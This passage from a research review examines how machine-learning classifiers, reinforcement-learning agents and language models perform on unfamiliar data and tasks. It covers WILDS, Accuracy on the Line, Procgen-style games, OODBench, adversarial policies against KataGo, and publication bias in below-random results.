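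| Playing new levels | Layouts, starting points or goal positions | Often unmeasured; below in one Procgen game and a small grid | Repeated actions, goals tied to a place | More varied levels, a view centred on the agent, a different action after a failure |
| Learning from a fixed log | Actions missing from the log | Mostly above, below for some methods and tasks | Overrated actions | Staying close to the log, lower estimates for unrecorded actions |
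| Language models in strategy games | Rules, or games with little published advice | Below for some small models, above for other systems | Invalid moves, short turns, poor choice of actions | A list of legal actions (slightly), reasoning before moving (for GPT-4) |
| Letter puzzles | The order of the alphabet, or symbols instead of letters | Above, but chance is almost zero | Trouble finding positions in the new list | Running short programs |
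| Games without instructions | Rules and goals | Above, but chance is almost zero | Forgotten conclusions, among others | Keeping earlier reasoning, newer models |

In most of these cases, the system had learned a pattern that held in training and applied it confidently where it no longer held. Colour predicted the label of most training digits, and the coin was always at the end of the training levels. The confidence matters too, because a classifier whose output drifts towards the class frequencies usually ends up near chance rather than below it.

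This description fits the small language models in hexfolk less well. Nobody has shown that ending a turn early helped them in training, and an invalid move may only mean that the model lost track of the rules.

The causes also need different remedies. If the colour classifier replaced half its answers with coin tosses, its accuracy on reversed images would rise from 17.1% to about 34%, and replacing all of them would raise it only to 50%. A little randomness is much more helpful to an agent stuck against a wall, and a passive hexfolk player would probably benefit from almost any extra action.

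### Natural changes in the data

Most of the classifiers that scored far below chance were tested on data that researchers had arranged to mislead them. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of shift between training and test data. In a diversity shift, the test inputs come from a region absent from the training data, but the process that produces the correct answers stays the same. In a correlation shift, a misleading association in the training data changes or reverses in the test data. Scores far below chance, like those on the coloured digits, usually come from a correlation shift.

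Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets in which the change arose naturally, for example because the test images came from a different hospital. Networks with standard training did worse on the unfamiliar data in all ten. These are six of the results:

| Task | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting tumours in tissue from a new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Identifying genetic changes in cells from new laboratory batches | 39.8% | 29.9% |
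| Identifying land use in later satellite images, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Completing method and class names in new code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Detecting toxic comments, average against worst group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Judging product reviews, average against the 10th percentile of users | 71.9% | 53.8% |

Koh and colleagues compared the networks' results on unfamiliar data with their results on familiar data, not with random guessing. A tissue sample either contains a tumour or doesn't, so a coin toss would be right 50% of the time, well below the network's 70.3%. A coin toss would also get 50% of the comments right in any group, slightly below the network's 56.0% in its worst group.

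A network may score lower on new data only because the new data are harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a network that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. To separate this effect from unfamiliarity, the researchers trained a second network on a mixture of old and new regions and tested both networks on the new ones. The second network scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so unfamiliarity caused much of the first network's drop in score.

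Methods designed for such changes rarely helped. IRM, which had looked promising on the coloured digits, lowered accuracy on the genetic changes from 29.9% to 8.2%. On the toxic comments, however, a method that concentrates on the group with the highest training loss raised accuracy in the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%.

These drops are not typical, because Koh and colleagues only accepted datasets with large ones. They also examined natural changes that had no appreciable effect, such as new locations when recognising objects from self-driving cars and new users when judging Yelp reviews, and left these out.

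### When familiar accuracy predicts unfamiliar accuracy

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested in *Accuracy on the Line* whether classifiers that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data. They trained more than 3,000 models, including neural networks and much older methods, and plotted one accuracy against the other on a stretched scale. For many changes in the data, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line, with an R² of 0.997 for a newly collected version of CIFAR-10 and 0.984 for the satellite images. Longer training, more data of the same kind or different settings moved models only along the line.

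The line usually lies below the line of equal accuracy, so the drop can be large even when the fit is good. Miller and colleagues also note that people do about equally well on the old and new versions of CIFAR-10, but networks do worse on the new one.

To explain the pattern, they analysed a simple case with two equally common classes. Each class forms a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions, and the two clouds lie on opposite sides of the origin. In the new data, the distance between their centres changes by a factor α and their spread by a factor γ, and the centres also shift in a random direction. For classifiers that separate the classes with a flat boundary,

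Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0 and one of 95% into about 1.64. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy on familiar data gets about 88% on new data, and one with 99% gets about 95%. The approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows.

Miller and colleagues assume that α is positive, so a classifier that beats chance on familiar data should also beat it on new data, apart from the approximation error. Greater spread alone can only push accuracy down towards 50%. If α were negative, however, the two classes would have changed places. With α/γ at −0.7, the classifier with 95% accuracy would fall to about 12%, and the one with 99% to about 5%. Similarly, the networks that scored highest in training on the coloured digits did worst on the reversed test.

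Some results do not follow the straight line. On the tumour images, networks with 95% accuracy for familiar hospitals scored between about 50% and 95% for the new one. This spread remained after averaging over ten training runs for each model. Still, the weakest of these networks scored near chance rather than far below it. The fit was also poor when Miller and colleagues added simple random noise to CIFAR-10 images (an R² of 0.44), but much better when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs (0.93).

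In more recent work on language models, results on one unfamiliar test set were a weak guide to results on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) trained models on sentence-pair datasets, including MNLI, and measured their accuracy on several unfamiliar test sets throughout training. After controlling for accuracy on familiar data, it found that accuracy on one unfamiliar test set did not reliably correlate with accuracy on another, and for some models the correlation was negative.

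### Agents with changed bodies and objects

Agents, too, often cope with moderate changes. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Packer, Gao and colleagues varied the physics of six simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a one-legged robot hop. They used a default setting, a moderate range of masses, lengths and forces around it, and an extreme range beyond that. They measured interpolation by training and testing on the moderate range. Their extrapolation score was the geometric mean of three success rates from tests outside the training range, so a very low rate in any one of the three lowered the score sharply.

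The researchers compared two standard methods, PPO and A2C, with two additions meant to help with novelty. EPOpt concentrates training on the variants where the agent does worst, and RL² gives the agent a memory so it can adapt to the variant it is in.

| Method | Default setting | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| PPO with EPOpt | 85% | 85% | 59% |
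| A2C with RL² | 46% | 46% | 34% |
| PPO with RL² | 22% | 30% | 21% |
| A2C with EPOpt | 2% | 8% | 2% |

Plain A2C extrapolated best, although EPOpt improved PPO. The three methods at the bottom of the table performed poorly even in the default setting, so their low scores reflect training difficulties more than novelty. The task also made a large difference. A2C balanced poles of unfamiliar weight and length 94% of the time, whereas PPO's success with the hopping robot fell from 86% in the default setting to 10% in extrapolation.

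Packer and colleagues give no random baseline, but random pushes would almost never keep a pole upright for the required 195 steps, so most of these agents probably performed well above random. The researchers also made the tests severe on purpose, choosing the extreme range so that an agent trained only on the default setting would fail there.

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, trained 11,520 policies to control a simulated robot finger. A network first learned to compress camera images into ten numbers, which the policies then used to reach for a cube or push it to a target. Success in reaching was 0% if the finger got no closer to the object and 100% if it touched it.

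Average success was 95% when the cube was replaced by a sphere in colours that the policies had trained on. It stayed above 80% with colours that were absent even from the image network's training data, although about three in ten policies missed the sphere by more than 5 cm on average. The researchers also tested 50 policies on a real robot with green and blue cubes, without further training, and about 80% of the policies brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube.

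These policies are good evidence that large failures are not inevitable, but the changes were fairly mild. A sphere looks different from a cube, yet the finger still has to go to the same place. Träuble and colleagues also chose the 50 policies because their image networks had done well in a separate test on real photographs. Performance in training predicted success with colours that were new only to the policy, but not with colours that were also new to the image network.

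### Larger and newer evaluations

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 deserve the most weight, because the systems they test are closer to those in use. Performance in these evaluations still drops on unfamiliar material, but few results are clearly below random.

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, put about 40,000 yes-or-no questions to ten models that process images and text. Nobody outside the companies that make these models knows exactly what they were trained on, so the researchers looked for objects that were probably underrepresented in the training data, either because they had little to do with the rest of the scene or because they had an unusual form. To find them, they ran several other image models. Objects that gave all of these models trouble went into the hard set, and objects that gave only some of them trouble went into the simple set.

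GPT-4o answered 86.7% of the familiar questions correctly, 74.9% of the simple unfamiliar ones and 58.9% of the hard ones. If yes and no are equally common, random guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4o did better than chance even on questions selected for their difficulty. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

A language model can keep some of its skill when the kind of task changes. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained a model on four kinds of simulated household task and tested it on two others. The model succeeded on 58.1% of tasks of one new kind and 36.0% of the other, compared with 42.8% and 21.2% for prompting without this training. A method that also trains the model to explore did even better.

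Extra training can also fail to improve performance on new tasks, or make it worse. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) trained small models to answer questions about what other people know and believe. On a test left out of training, the models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% before. In the worst case, accuracy on another test fell from 27% to 14.5%, though this drop alone does not show that the model did worse than random guessing.

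Small changes in wording are a milder form of novelty. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) changed details of the prompt, such as replacing spaces with tabs, and found that models' results were far more stable than chance would explain on every benchmark tested. This is reassuring about formatting changes but shows little about how models perform on new tasks.

*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few recent comparisons to include a random agent throughout. Four models took part in ten psychology experiments through an ordinary web browser, ten times each. In the foraging experiment, the player collects rewards from a patch that yields less and less, and has to decide when moving to a fresh one is worthwhile. All four models scored below the random agent because they almost never left a patch.

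Half of the score depends on whether the player's choices show the same patterns as people's, such as staying longer when travel carries a larger penalty, rather than on the reward collected. A random agent gets half marks for each pattern its choices happen to lean towards, while a player that never leaves gives researchers little to measure. The result therefore doesn't show that the models earned less reward than a random forager would have. It does closely resemble the result in hexfolk, where small models also did too little, though the passive models here were capable of operating a web page.

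*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a wide range of results and concludes that people keep a decisive advantage on genuinely novel problems. One of its main examples is ARC-AGI-2, on which frontier systems scored under 5% when it was released in 2025. The paper acknowledges that the human advantage has been shrinking from one benchmark to the next. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 later in 2026 weaken its conclusion further, at least for short puzzle games, although training on similar games may have contributed to those scores.

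### The worst case

An evaluation that averages over many unfamiliar inputs can miss a rare but complete failure. The best-known example comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The opponents do not play Go well, but they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo by leading it into serious blunders.

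People can use the same strategy without a computer's help. Marcus reports in *David beats Go-liath* that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games. The strategy does poorly against strong human players.

If such a position arose by accident in one of every thousand ordinary games and the program lost those games, its average results would hardly change, and tests against ordinary opponents would probably not reveal the problem. But an opponent who knows how to reach the position can do so in nearly every game. The frequency of a failure therefore depends on who chooses the situations. Miller and colleagues make the same point about their formula, which no longer holds if someone who knows the classifiers chooses how the data will change.

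The weakness has been hard to remove. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, two based on further training against such attacks and one on a different network design. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old ones, so the defended programs had apparently learned to handle particular examples rather than the general idea behind them.

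Marcus takes Pelrine's victory as a reminder that systems trained on enormous amounts of data may not apply what they know to new circumstances. The result shows that a program that is superhuman on average can still make mistakes a good human player would avoid. It doesn't show how KataGo handles unfamiliar positions in general, because the opponents had learned to find the ones it handles worst. People may have similar blind spots, but nobody could practically train an opponent against a human professional in the same way to find them. The win rates also don't show whether KataGo did worse than random play, because it won fewer than 3% of the games and a random player would probably lose nearly all of them too.

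Models also occasionally fail disastrously without an opponent. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 business simulation in which every model tested had some runs that ended in a loop of failures it could not escape. Results varied so much between runs that a model's average result was a poor guide to its worst run.

### What gets published

Researchers are more likely to write up a network that loses to random play than one that does slightly worse than usual, and readers are more likely to remember it. This can make such failures seem much more common than they are. If 5% of all tests on unfamiliar inputs gave a result below random, and researchers published 80% of those results and 20% of the others, about 17% of published results would be below random. These percentages are invented, because nobody knows how many tests go unpublished. Companies, by contrast, have an incentive to announce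 the tests on which their systems do well.

Missing random-action baselines make it even harder to estimate how often these failures occur. Most of the game-playing experiments described earlier did not report one, so readers can easily mistake a large drop in performance for a result below random. A missing baseline can also hide a result that is below random, as in Charniak's small grid.

Two studies described earlier come closest to a systematic count. In D4RL, 27 of the 378 combinations of method and task (7%) scored more than one point below random. In the card and dice games, the language models' decisions were clearly worse than random in 39 of 180 comparisons (22%). The first figure covers nine methods from 2020 or earlier and the second covers only three open models, so neither is a general rate.

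A better estimate would require researchers to choose the unfamiliar situations before seeing any results, include a random player in every test, and train each network several times. Lucca's experiment with hexfolk met the first two conditions, but for only one game.
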